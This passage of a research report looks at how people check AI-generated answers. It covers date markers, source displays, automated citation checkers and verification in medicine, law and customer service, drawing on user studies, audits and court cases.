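Everything the chatbot said about sunscreen was correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement, and the experiment couldn't show whether a notice helps people reject a wrong answer.

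Like this notice and the general warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", a cutoff note looks the same beside every answer. It does give some users more information, since someone who asks about last week's election result can see that the model's training data doesn't cover it. But the user has to realize that the fact could have changed since the cutoff. Someone who asks about a drug dose and assumes it is settled has no reason to connect the note with their question.

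Any effect of date markers could also wear off. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed reminder to verify AI advice, and warns that people may learn to ignore such messages, as they do with repeated false alarms. The experiment was too short to test this.

### What people said and did on health websites

Health websites posed the same problem long before chatbots. MedlinePlus' *Information Quality*, a US government guide, advises readers to check that health information is current and compares two example sites. One gives the date its information was last reviewed. The other has only a slogan about helping families "since 2015", the year the organization began. A reader who glances at the second site for a date will find one, but it doesn't show how old the advice is.

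Pew Research Center's *Online Health Search 2006* (2006) asked Americans who looked up health information online how often they checked its source and date.

| Said they checked the source and date | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | about 25% | about 15% |
| Most of the time | about 25% | about 10% |
| Only sometimes, hardly ever or never | about 50% | about 75% |

Pew identified health seekers somewhat differently in the two years, so the decline is less certain than it looks. The question also asked about checking sources and dates together. Taken literally, the 15% is a minimum for the share who always checked dates, because it leaves out people who always checked the date but only sometimes checked the source. But people tend to report more checking than they do.

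Readers often had little to check. Pew cites a government-commissioned review of 102 health websites, which found that only 2% of the frequently visited sites and 0.1% of the less popular ones disclosed how they updated their content. These figures don't show how many pages had a date, because a site could date its pages without explaining how it updated them.

Eysenbach and Köhler (2002), in *How do consumers search for and appraise health information*, compared how people said they judged health websites with what they did when searching. Focus group participants in Heidelberg, Germany, said they relied mainly on a site's source, design, official or scientific appearance, language and ease of use. The researchers then watched 17 people, six of them from the focus groups, search for answers to health questions. None of the 17 opened an "about us" page or a disclaimer. The researchers later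 went through 86 answers with 12 of these people, and the 12 could name the website or the organization behind it for only 18 answers. The sites had disclosed this information, but the participants hadn't paid attention to it.

The observers reported on sources, not dates, so the study doesn't show that people ignored dates too. It was also small, and the answers had no consequences for the participants. People looking up their own illness might have been more careful.

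One participant did use a date, saying that a page marked "Last updated in 1998" was reason enough to leave. The same person judged another site to be frequently updated because it had advice about anthrax, shortly after the anthrax letters in the United States. The advice was good evidence that the anthrax page was recent, but weaker evidence about the rest of the site. An AI answer that mentions a recent event could also seem up to date, even if the sentence that matters comes from an old page.

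Some participants also made errors much like the voter's. In six cases, participants looking for German abortion law ended up on an Austrian or Swiss website, and only half of them noticed. The pages may have been accurate, but they described another country's law, just as the voter's page described another election.

### Does newer information seem more credible?

Google News once put three cues beside each story: the name of the source, the time since the story broke, and the number of related articles. In *News cues*, Sundar, Knobloch-Westerwick and Hastall (2007) varied all three in an online experiment with 523 people, using two levels of source credibility, three of recency and six of related-article count. Participants judged how credible and newsworthy the stories were and how likely they would be to click on them. The source mattered most. When it was not very credible, there was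 some sign that the cues had a combined effect.

Xu (2013), in *Social Recommendation, Source Credibility, and Recency Effects of News Cues*, ran a similar experiment on a website where readers voted for stories. The number of votes had the most influence on credibility and on whether people would click. Recency and a credible source together made a story seem more newsworthy, but a reader can find a story more newsworthy without thinking it more likely to be true.

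Neither paper's summary reports that recency alone made news more credible, or gives the size of its effect. Another experiment, with mock Twitter pages, found that the recency of the tweets affected how credible people found the page's owner by changing how much thought they gave to what they saw.

In all these experiments the researchers set the dates themselves, so a recent date was not evidence that a story was true, and any effect came from the date itself. The experiments measured impressions and intentions, so they can't show whether dates help people reject outdated information.

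A date also helps only readers who look at it. In a laboratory study of 40 people forming first impressions of online news articles, most paid more attention to the headline and main image than to details such as the publisher, author and date.

### Labels on old news

Some publishers have made dates harder to miss. According to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Helping readers make sense of digital news*, Guardian staff noticed in March 2019 that an old story about a bombing in Pakistan was getting many visits from Facebook. People were deliberately sharing it as if it were new. The next month, the newspaper began adding the year to the images that appear when someone shares an old article on social media.

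According to BBC News' *Guardian to flag old news on social media*, social networks showed a shared article as a card with a headline, a picture and a short summary, but no date. The Guardian couldn't change the card's layout, so it put the year in the picture for articles more than 12 months old. One six-year-old story, about horse meat in supermarket products, had seemed to go viral on Facebook every February.

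The Guardian also moved the warning about old articles on its own pages from under the time stamp at the side to above the headline and highlighted it in yellow, Tobitt reported for the trade publication Press Gazette. One warning quoted by Nieman Lab reads "This article is more than 3 years old", so readers don't have to work out the article's age from a date.

Hegeman (2020), in *Providing People With Additional Context About Content They Share*, announced that Facebook would show a warning screen when someone tried to share a news article more than 90 days old, but would still let them share it. Two months later, Facebook added a similar screen for links about COVID-19, showing how recent the content was and where it came from. It exempted posts from health authorities to avoid slowing the spread of their information, which suggests that it expected the screen to discourage some sharing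 of accurate posts too.

None of these accounts reports a measured effect on what readers believed or shared, so the labels are better evidence that publishers thought they would help than that they did. Hegeman cites internal research that timeliness helps people decide what to read, trust and share, but gives no figures.

They also deal with a simpler problem than AI answers do. An old report of a bombing can be entirely accurate, and the reader only has to learn when the bombing happened. Someone who asks a chatbot about a price or a dose needs to know whether it still holds, and age is only a rough guide to that. If a fact has the same chance *r* of changing in each period, then after *n* periods:

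chance that it has changed = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose a price has a 5% chance of changing each week, and a recommended dose has a 2% chance of changing each year. After 90 days, or about 13 weeks, the price has a 49% chance of being out of date and the dose has about a 0.5% chance. A warning at 90 days would come too late for many prices and would nearly always be a false alarm for doses.

### Reading a date beside an AI answer

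These findings give reasons to expect certain mistakes with AI answers, but not estimates of how common they would be.

| | The fact still holds | The fact has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recent date | Reassures the reader correctly | Reassures the reader wrongly |
| Old date | May lead the reader to reject a correct answer | Gives a useful warning |
| No date | Gives no help | May leave the reader unaware of the problem |

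The most serious risk of adding dates is that they wrongly reassure people. This only requires people to treat a recent date as a good sign without asking what it refers to. Interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest how people could misunderstand a date. Participants disagreed about what a chatbot's confidence percentage meant, and some changed their interpretation during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked its answer. Similarly, a user could mistake the date a system retrieved a page for the date someone checked the fact.

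A missing date is easy to overlook because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. The participants in Heidelberg missed information about sources even when the sites provided it. Chatbots could explicitly label undated sources, for example with "date unknown", but a label that appeared beside half the sources might soon lose its effect.

### The missing experiment

To test whether date markers help, researchers could give people AI answers to questions about facts that can change. Some answers would be current and others outdated, and each would have a randomly chosen marker or none. The researchers would record whether people noticed the marker, what they thought it meant, whether they opened the source, and whether they accepted the answer.

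As in the experiment with Theta, the relevant result is the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A date marker helps if it widens that gap, as these invented results illustrate.

| Marker | Accepted outdated answers | Accepted current answers | Change in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | |
| General cutoff note | 70% | 80% | 0 |
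| Recent retrieval date | 88% | 93% | −5 |
| Statement of when the fact applies | 50% | 88% | +28 |

In this example, the cutoff note makes people more suspicious without helping them tell outdated answers from current ones. The retrieval date makes them worse at telling the two apart, because it reassures them most when the answer is outdated.

The experiment should include old pages with new dates and old pages whose facts still hold. If every old date came with an outdated answer, participants could do well by rejecting anything old, which would often be a mistake outside the experiment. Some participants should use the system for several weeks, because a single session can't show whether they would stop noticing the markers.

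## Which displays make checking easier, and do they change decisions?

Better displays can speed up checking and get people to look at more evidence, but it is much less clear that they improve decisions. In two small experiments from 2026, checking was faster but accuracy did not improve significantly. In a third, scientists and engineers who saw detailed evidence trusted an AI less, but edited its drafts about as much as before.

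### Where the sources appear

*Seeing to Think?* compared four ways of showing each source's title, website and a short extract. A collapsible list hid these details until the user pressed a "Used Sources" button. A hover card showed them when the user pointed at a citation mark. A footer listed them under the answer, and a side panel placed them level with the sentence that cited them. In all four, clicking opened the source itself.

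Each of the 372 US participants used one display to write a short essay on universal health care, social media regulation or inheritable gene editing. They had to cite at least four sources and exchange at least four rounds of messages with an AI that searched the web. The median session took about 23 minutes.

| Average per participant | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Side panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
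| Hovers over source details | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers over citation marks | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Clicks on source details | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Clicks on citation marks | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Time reading opened sources | 69 seconds | 23 seconds | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |

People hovered over the details far more often when they were always on the screen, though some of those hovers may have been the pointer passing over a card on its way elsewhere. People rarely opened a source with any display. They did so slightly less than once per round of messages with the collapsible list and about once every four rounds with the hover card, although the AI showed each person about 26 citations in total.

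So the display that hid the most led people to open the most sources. The researchers suggest that deliberately opening something commits people to reading it. Clicking may also have been the quickest way to find out what a citation was, whereas hover card users had already seen an extract. If so, a preview partly replaces the page, which saves time except in cases like the voter's, where the extract doesn't settle the question.

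The display did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI. The researchers take this as good news for designers, who could add some friction without losing users' trust. But a display that makes bad sources easier to spot ought to lower trust in the answers that cite them.

GPT-5.1 scored the essays on six critical thinking skills, including how well they combined sources and weighed evidence. Going by the paper's rounded estimates, the side panel compares with the collapsible list like this:

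difference in overall score = −0.36 + 0.02 × citations shown

With 10 citations, side-panel users score 0.16 lower than hover-card users. The two groups score the same at 18 citations, and side-panel users score 0.16 higher at 26. Because these figures are rounded, the crossover could be anywhere from about 14 to 24 citations. The researchers think the panel acts as a kind of external memory, which is useful only when there is a lot to keep track of. Hover-card users also did better as citations increased, but of the six skills, the improvement was significant only for evaluating the strength of evidence.

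The displays also suited different ways of working. After inserting a citation, people with the hover card went straight back to writing 39% of the time. People with the side panel went on to look at another source half the time. Looking at another source interrupts the writing but may help people compare sources.

The essay scores are weak evidence about decisions. The essays averaged only about 125 words, a language model graded them, and the study didn't measure whether their claims were true. The researchers randomly assigned the display but not the number of citations, which depended on the conversation. Everyone had to cite four sources, so some of the hovering was probably to find something to cite rather than to check the answers. About 61% of participants stopped chatting as soon as they finished the four required rounds.

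### Matching each claim to a passage

Showing the exact passage saves the reader from searching for it, and can reveal errors that the reader might miss with only a link. In an example from *VArify*, a food science database lists pineapple as containing ozone. The sentence cited as support describes pineapple that had been treated with ozone, so the software that built the database had mistaken a treatment for an ingredient.

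*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits both the AI's answer and the papers behind it into single claims and matches them. Teal cards show the relevant claims from the papers that appear in the answer, and red cards show those the answer left out. The red cards can therefore reveal a missing exception, which citations can't do because they only support what the answer contains.

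Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars missions. Each used PaperTrail for one draft and a plainer display for the other. The plainer display also showed exact passages when people clicked a highlighted sentence, so the experiment tested what PaperTrail's claim matching added.

| | Plainer display | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
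| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words changed, added or removed ÷ words in the longer version)

The researchers offer several reasons why lower trust didn't lead to more editing. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, as the instructions suggested 20 minutes per draft and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. The display was also cluttered, and on a small laptop some panels showed only a line or two of text. The researchers also argue that people under pressure rely on quick, intuitive thinking even when they know they should be careful. Participants got no feedback on whether their edits improved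 the text, so they couldn't learn when their doubts were worth acting on. One participant didn't believe that everything the AI wrote was accurate but thought it was "close enough" for the task.

The measure of reliance may have hidden some of the effect. If a draft has 200 words and one wrong number, correcting the number gives a score of 0.995, almost the same as leaving the mistake in. Someone who rewrites the whole draft in their own words but keeps the wrong number gets a score near zero. One participant asked questions to verify the AI's responses but made no edits, which counted as complete reliance. The experiment therefore shows that people rewrote about as much as before, but it doesn't show that they missed as many errors.

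The matching can also go wrong. On two sets of scientific texts with known claims, the system found 62% of the claims in one and 88% in the other. If it misses a claim in a paper, it can't list that claim among the omissions, and a reader who sees no red cards may wrongly conclude the answer is complete. Even a correct match takes the claim out of context. One participant thought AI errors often came from "stripping context" and wanted more help finding a claim's original location.

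### Showing where to look first

A long answer contains more claims than most people will check, so a display can also help by ranking them. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that highlights doubtful parts of an answer and lists them in order of priority. The system scores individual facts and statements mainly by how confident the model was in generating them, and also looks for parts of the answer that seem to conflict. When the user selects an item, the system explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search. It doesn't supply citations as evidence.

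In the experiment, 18 participants aged 18 to 26 imagined that they had to check an AI-written text before passing it to a teammate. They could check only five items in each text. They used U-Lens for one text and, for another, a display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 3.52 minutes | 2.65 minutes |
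| Checks out of five spent on items without an error | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Choosing the right items to check matters as much as checking quickly. With U-Lens, an average of 4.87 of the five checks were on items that contained an error, compared with 3.25 with the sentence labels. That works out to 0.37 errors reached per minute of checking with U-Lens, compared with 0.18 with the labels.

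That advantage would probably shrink in ordinary use, because the researchers left out nearly flawless texts. In a mostly correct answer, even the highest-ranked items may be true.

A ranking also draws attention away from whatever it leaves out. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six worried that jumping between marked items would break up their reading or weaken their understanding of the whole text. Another spent some of the time saved looking for problems outside the marked parts. Eight of the 18 found the explanations too long or repetitive. One felt that part of their thinking "had been handed over" to the system.

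Scores that depend on a model's confidence could be especially likely to miss outdated facts. If a model learned an old dose from thousands of documents, it may give that dose with high confidence, and the score would then put it near the bottom of the list. Mei and colleagues didn't test this.

### Opening the page at the right place

A link is less useful when an AI agent has searched and filtered a website, because the link may open the page without the agent's search and filters. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It chose the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user who followed an ordinary link might have to repeat those steps to notice the wrong location.

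HANSEL reopens the pages the agent relied on, restores the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red. The user can correct the location right there. It also leaves out pages that aren't needed to verify the answer. In 96 recorded tasks, agents visited an average of 5.2 pages, of which only 2.2 were needed.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers from agents, four with HANSEL and four with a display of the answer and its source links, and both displays included a log of the agent's steps. In trials that ended with a correct answer, participants took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the other display. They finished 23 of 46 such trials (50%) without leaving HANSEL, compared with 2 of 42 (4.8%) without leaving the other display. These averages leave out people who were quick but wrong, though the time saving was about the same across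 all trials.

Staying inside the interface is convenient, but it makes people depend more on what the interface shows. Two annotators reviewed 532 highlighted snippets from the recorded tasks and found 86 (16%) invalid because they were not visible on the page or were irrelevant to the answer. In some cases, the language model that chose the snippets had returned its own reasoning instead of text from the page. The system also missed about 14% of the pages that mattered. A user will probably notice a missing highlight, but a highlight on a genuine yet irrelevant sentence is more misleading because the evidence appears to have been matched to the answer already.

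HANSEL's pages are live, so if a price has changed since the agent's visit, the user sees the new price, which is the one they need. But they can no longer see the evidence the agent used, and they may blame the agent for an answer that was right at the time.

### Faster, but more accurate?

People using U-Lens and HANSEL were right more often, but in neither experiment was the overall difference statistically significant.

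| Share correct | Comparison display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| U-Lens: judgments about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| HANSEL: all answers submitted | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| HANSEL: when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| HANSEL: when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |

The tools may improve accuracy, but both experiments were too small to establish it. HANSEL's advantage of 7 percentage points is the difference between 46 and 42 correct answers out of 56. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 500 answers per display. Reliably detecting the 10-point difference with U-Lens would take about 340 checks per display, and the experiment had at most 90.

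HANSEL significantly increased people's confidence in their answers, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. But when the agent was wrong, participants submitted a wrong answer in about a third of trials. Some of them checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were right. In the experiment with Theta, sources also raised people's confidence. Extra confidence could do harm in a high-stakes decision if it persuades someone not to seek a second opinion.

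A display that makes checking faster has some value even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because under the rule for deciding when to check, more claims are worth checking when each check takes less time. But participants in both experiments were told to check, so neither experiment shows whether a faster display would lead people to check answers they would otherwise have accepted.

### Making people look before they accept

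Friction is a deliberate obstacle that slows people down so that they think. The system described in *VArify* first shows users a summary of the facts it has retrieved. The answer appears only after they tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed these facts and looked for errors.

Researchers watched five graduate students use a chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. They had planted errors, for example by reversing positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Three of the students described reading the answer first, and one of them then looked in the tables for entries that supported it. Another student relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe." Students also mistook repeated names for a sign of importance and the order of the rows for a ranking. Neatly arranged evidence can apparently make an answer more convincing even when it doesn't support the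 answer.

Showing the evidence before the answer should make it harder to read the evidence only to confirm the answer. However, a ticked box doesn't prove that anyone read the evidence, and the researchers warn that people eventually bypass trivial interruptions. They hope a useful summary will give people a reason to stop. Six food science researchers later tried the system, and some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer. The study was qualitative and had no comparison display, so it can't show whether the interruption changed anyone's decisions.

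Martin-Boyle and colleagues think PaperTrail took so much effort to use that people fell back on the AI's draft. They suggest a simple display by default, with detailed evidence for complex or disputed questions. This would spare people needless work, but the system would have to identify which questions need the detail. Complexity alone is not enough to go by, because a simple question about a dose can matter more than a complex one about history.

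### Can software do the checking?

Software can already check whether a reference exists and whether its details are right. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes the demand for such tools. The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. ICLR 2026, another AI conference, used an automated checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but reported a significant number of false alarms.

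False alarms are a serious problem even for a checker that sounds accurate. Suppose it catches 90% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and that 5% of citations are bad. Out of 1,000 citations:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good citations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alerts are right, or 32%. Good citations are so much more common that a tenth of them outnumber nearly all the bad ones. The general formula is:

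share of alerts that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *d* is the share of bad citations the checker catches, *f* is the share of good ones it flags, and *b* is the share of all citations that are bad. In this example, *f* would have to fall from 10% to about 4.7% for half of the alerts to be right.

The checker is still useful because a person who reviews the 140 citations it flags, instead of all 1,000, can find 45 of the 50 bad ones. Only 0.6% of the citations that pass are bad. An alert doesn't prove that a citation is bad, so each flagged citation still needs a closer look.

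Kim and colleagues tested real checkers on references with known errors, such as invented papers, swapped authors, and titles with a word or two changed. They consider 2% a realistic share of bad references for a conference. The last column shows the formula's result at that share.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references wrongly flagged | Alerts that are right if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
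| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| The researchers' own tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Gemini's alerts were the most reliable among the independent checkers, but it missed more than half of the bad references. The combination in the last row, which sends a reference to Claude only when a rule-based tool is uncertain, did far better. But the researchers developed that tool alongside the test, so they treat its result as an upper limit.

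Letting GPT-5.1 search databases helped it catch more bad references but did not make its alerts more reliable. No database contains every paper, and the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or its details conflict with a record. If a reference is missing from just one database, the software should leave the decision to a person.

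Recent papers caused even more false alarms. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% in the main test, where most papers were older. Eight of the 12 models flagged between 60% and 89% of the recent papers, probably because the papers were newer than their training data. Two Claude models with later cutoffs flagged only 7% and 12%, although they may have seen some of those papers in training. An author who cites the latest evidence could therefore get more false alarms than one who relies on older papers.

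None of these tools checks whether a paper supports the statement that cites it. Such errors seem to be much more common than the ones these tools look for, which makes alerts about them easier to trust. If 30.6% of citations distort their sources, as in the CITETRACE audit, a checker with the same rates (catching 90% of errors and wrongly flagging 10% of sound citations) would be right in 80% of its alerts. Those rates are harder to achieve here, though, because the software has to get the full text, interpret it and work out which period it applies to.

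A checker also makes the errors it misses harder to find. In the example with 1,000 citations, five bad ones pass along with 855 good ones, and nothing distinguishes them. A reader who assumes the software caught all the bad citations has less reason to open those sources than if there had been no checker.

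## What happens in medicine, law, news and elections?

A health answer can be well supported by its citations and still be bad advice. When researchers tested Google's AI Overviews on health questions in September 2026, overviews supported by their sources scored no better against doctors' standards than unsupported ones. Similarly, a legal answer may cite a genuine ruling that a higher court has since overturned. A news answer may cite an article that was right this morning but is now out of date, and an election answer may cite what looks like a local news site but is run by a political organization.

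### Health answers and doctors' standards

*Does the Citation Matter?* uses 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. For each question, doctors had listed what a good answer should include and avoid. For example, an answer gains points under one criterion for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses points under another for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 marked the overviews against the doctors' lists.

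| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Available points earned for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Available points earned for completeness | 21.6% |
| Overviews with a wrong or harmful claim that doctors had specifically warned against | 22.2% of 2,065 |
| Emergency questions where the overview urged care with the right urgency | 94.9% of 413 |

Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and false statements for 11%. A reader who opened every link would check the statements in the overview, but nothing on the screen would show that a warning was missing.

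The cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the cited statements, and a fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the cited pages.

The correlation between this kind of support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews with no sources scored about as well as those with sources (40.4% and 39.2%). The researchers suggest that the sources may be out of date or out of line with medical consensus, that Gemini may answer mainly from its training, or that it may look for citations after writing the answer. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

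Noise could also be hiding a weak relationship. The researchers could test only about four statements per cited overview, and their automated judge disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements. Such errors push a correlation toward zero. Among shorter questions, the correlation was still only 0.06. The comparison with unsourced overviews is weak for a different reason: those overviews answered longer and harder questions.

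Google cited no sources in 17.6% of its AI overviews for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. Question length explains part of this difference. Among questions of up to 44 words, unsourced overviews were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

One of the audit's checklists gave pages credit for showing publication and update dates, named authors, references and disclosures. Pages cited in the overviews scored slightly lower on dates than Google's ordinary top results. But overviews that cited pages with higher overall checklist scores were, if anything, very slightly less accurate and complete. The researchers suspect that consumer health sites and blogs often name their authors regardless of how good their advice is. A date helps readers look for a newer guideline, but it is weak evidence that the advice is good.

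### What a medical check requires

In a 2025 test called SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues found that 50% to 90% of language models' health answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, according to *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026). *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, reports that working links did not ensure full support, even for models with retrieval.

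These are percentages of whole answers, and an answer fails if even one statement in it is weak. They can't be compared with the 57% from the audit of AI Overviews, which is a percentage of statements.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* divides a medical check into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for this person and what they intend to do. The third requires the most knowledge because it covers the study's design, how current the source is, which patients it applies to and who is responsible for it. A dosing guideline for adults can be genuine, up to date and accurately quoted but still dangerous for a child. The reader also has to check for a newer edition or a retraction.

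At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, information scientists write evidence summaries to answer doctors' clinical questions, and each summary has historically taken about eight hours on average. *Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots' Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2025) compares 45 of these summaries with answers from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3 and Microsoft's Copilot.

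| How the 225 chatbot answers compared with the experts' summaries | Answers |
|---|---|
| Same content | 47 |
| No disagreement, but only the expert added something | 81 |
| No disagreement, but each added something | 51 |
| No disagreement, but only the chatbot added something | 19 |
| Disagreement on one point | 26 |
| Nothing in common | 1 |

In at least 132 of the 225 answers (59%), the chatbot left out something that the expert had included, while outright disagreement was much rarer. The overviews showed the same pattern, though these answers came from older models. The comparison is a limited test of accuracy because no clinician reviewed the experts' summaries, and one of the two people who judged the chatbots' answers against each summary had written it. The team also did not assess whether the extra material in the answers or the summaries was correct or relevant.

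Primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, described quick ways to check a model's output. They compared it with what they knew, reread it, trusted their gut feeling or challenged the model with more questions. Some also considered whether the cited sources were reliable, which gave them a sense of security. One chose Perplexity because it shows its sources.

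Doctors can check a chatbot's answer against their own knowledge, which probably works well for familiar problems. It works least well after a recent change, because an outdated answer will look right to a doctor who learned the old dose. Citing a reliable source doesn't solve this unless the doctor checks which edition the chatbot cited.

### What patients notice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. Five of the pieces were inaccurate, seven included a disclaimer, and the tone varied.

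On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. They did best with the inaccurate advice about heartburn, which only 11% accepted as accurate. They did worst with the inaccurate advice about headache, one of the more worrying symptoms, which 36% accepted and another 23% were neutral about. People could often recognize bad advice about common problems, but not reliably.

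A confident or tentative tone made little difference. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. These results describe patterns, not causes, because this was a survey rather than a randomized experiment. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and the disclaimers varied in wording and were attached to particular replies. If people were more cautious about a reply with a disclaimer, the symptom could have been the reason. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the advice's accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review.

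People with health questions sometimes look beyond the AI's answer. In 2024, Wardle, Urbani and Wang listened to 27 people think aloud while they searched with Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa (*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, 2025). Each person looked up whether the plant St. John's wort treats depression, as well as a question of their own. One asked whether to take two antibiotic pills after missing one, and another asked whether a grandmother's medicines were safe after eye surgery.

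Participants frequently skipped the AI Overview and went to the ordinary results. They used ChatGPT even when they doubted it, often to get keywords or a summary that they could take elsewhere. Their choice of tool depended partly on how serious the problem was. They seem much more careful than the 1% click rate in Pew's logs would suggest, and people may be more careful with health questions, which those logs mixed with everything else. But AI Overviews were new at the time, and the interviewers asked participants whether they trusted what they saw, which reminds people to check.

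A more accurate model doesn't guarantee better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public used leading language models for help with ten medical scenarios. These participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their ordinary resources. Some of the error must therefore have come from the exchange between person and model, which an audit of the model's answers can't detect.

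When a doctor uses a chatbot, the doctor can catch its mistakes before they affect the patient. One Dutch doctor in the primary care interviews described validating the output as part of the job. Someone who asks Google directly has no doctor to check the answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* recommends that Google hold its overviews to the standards it uses to rank health pages, and that it withhold them or refer people to a doctor when a question is too complex or risky. Google would first have to recognize those questions, and the overviews failed to recommend care with the right urgency in about 21 of the 413 emergency questions.

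### Lawyers who have to check

Lawyers are less able to leave checking to others. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers who filed documents with fabricated citations. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the courts treated these citations as a professional failure to verify rather than as excusable errors by a tool.

A lawyer checking a citation has to confirm that the case exists, read enough of it to see whether the court decided the point or merely mentioned it, and find out whether it is still good law. Suppose a brief cites a 2015 appeal ruling on how much notice a landlord must give. The ruling is genuine and the quotation is exact, but a higher court overturned it in 2024. The 2015 text predates that decision, so a lawyer who reads only that text will find nothing wrong. To catch such changes, lawyers use databases called citators, which list the later decisions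 that have followed, criticized or overruled a case.

Some lawyers still cite fabricated cases, even though they have the tools to check citations and a duty to use them. In early incidents, many said they hadn't known that an AI could invent a case. That explanation has become harder to believe as more sanctions have been reported. Another possibility is that skipping the check usually does no harm, so some lawyers come to think it's unnecessary.

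If an AI fabricated one in 200 citations (a rate invented for illustration), each independently of the others, about 86% of briefs with 30 citations would contain no fabricated case. A lawyer who filed five such briefs without checking would have a 47% chance that all five were clean, and could then reasonably feel that looking up every case would have wasted billable time. Over 50 briefs, the chance of filing no fabricated cases would be less than one in a thousand.

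Citations can also go unchecked when two people each rely on the other to check them. A junior lawyer may expect the partner who signs the brief to look up the cases, while the partner assumes the junior already has. An AI draft makes this easier to miss, because its neatly formatted citations suggest that someone has read the cases.

Law has an unusual safeguard because the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up the cases in a brief, whereas nobody is checking a patient's conversation with a chatbot for mistakes. Fabricated cases are therefore more likely to be discovered than most AI errors, and the number of court sanctions reflects detection as much as how often lawyers make the mistake. That number is also a weaker measure of subtler errors. It is easy to prove that a case doesn't exist, but a lawyer who overstates a real one may be able to defend the claim as an argument.

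### When a company's chatbot is wrong

Customers don't have a lawyer's duty to verify. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's misleading information because the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected that argument.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude from this case and the court sanctions that responsibility seems to depend on how organizations and professionals verify AI output, not only on whether they disclosed that it could be wrong. In both situations, the party held responsible for the error had passed the AI's statement on to someone else. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may therefore give a company only limited protection. It also does little to protect customers, since general warnings have weak and mixed effects on behavior.

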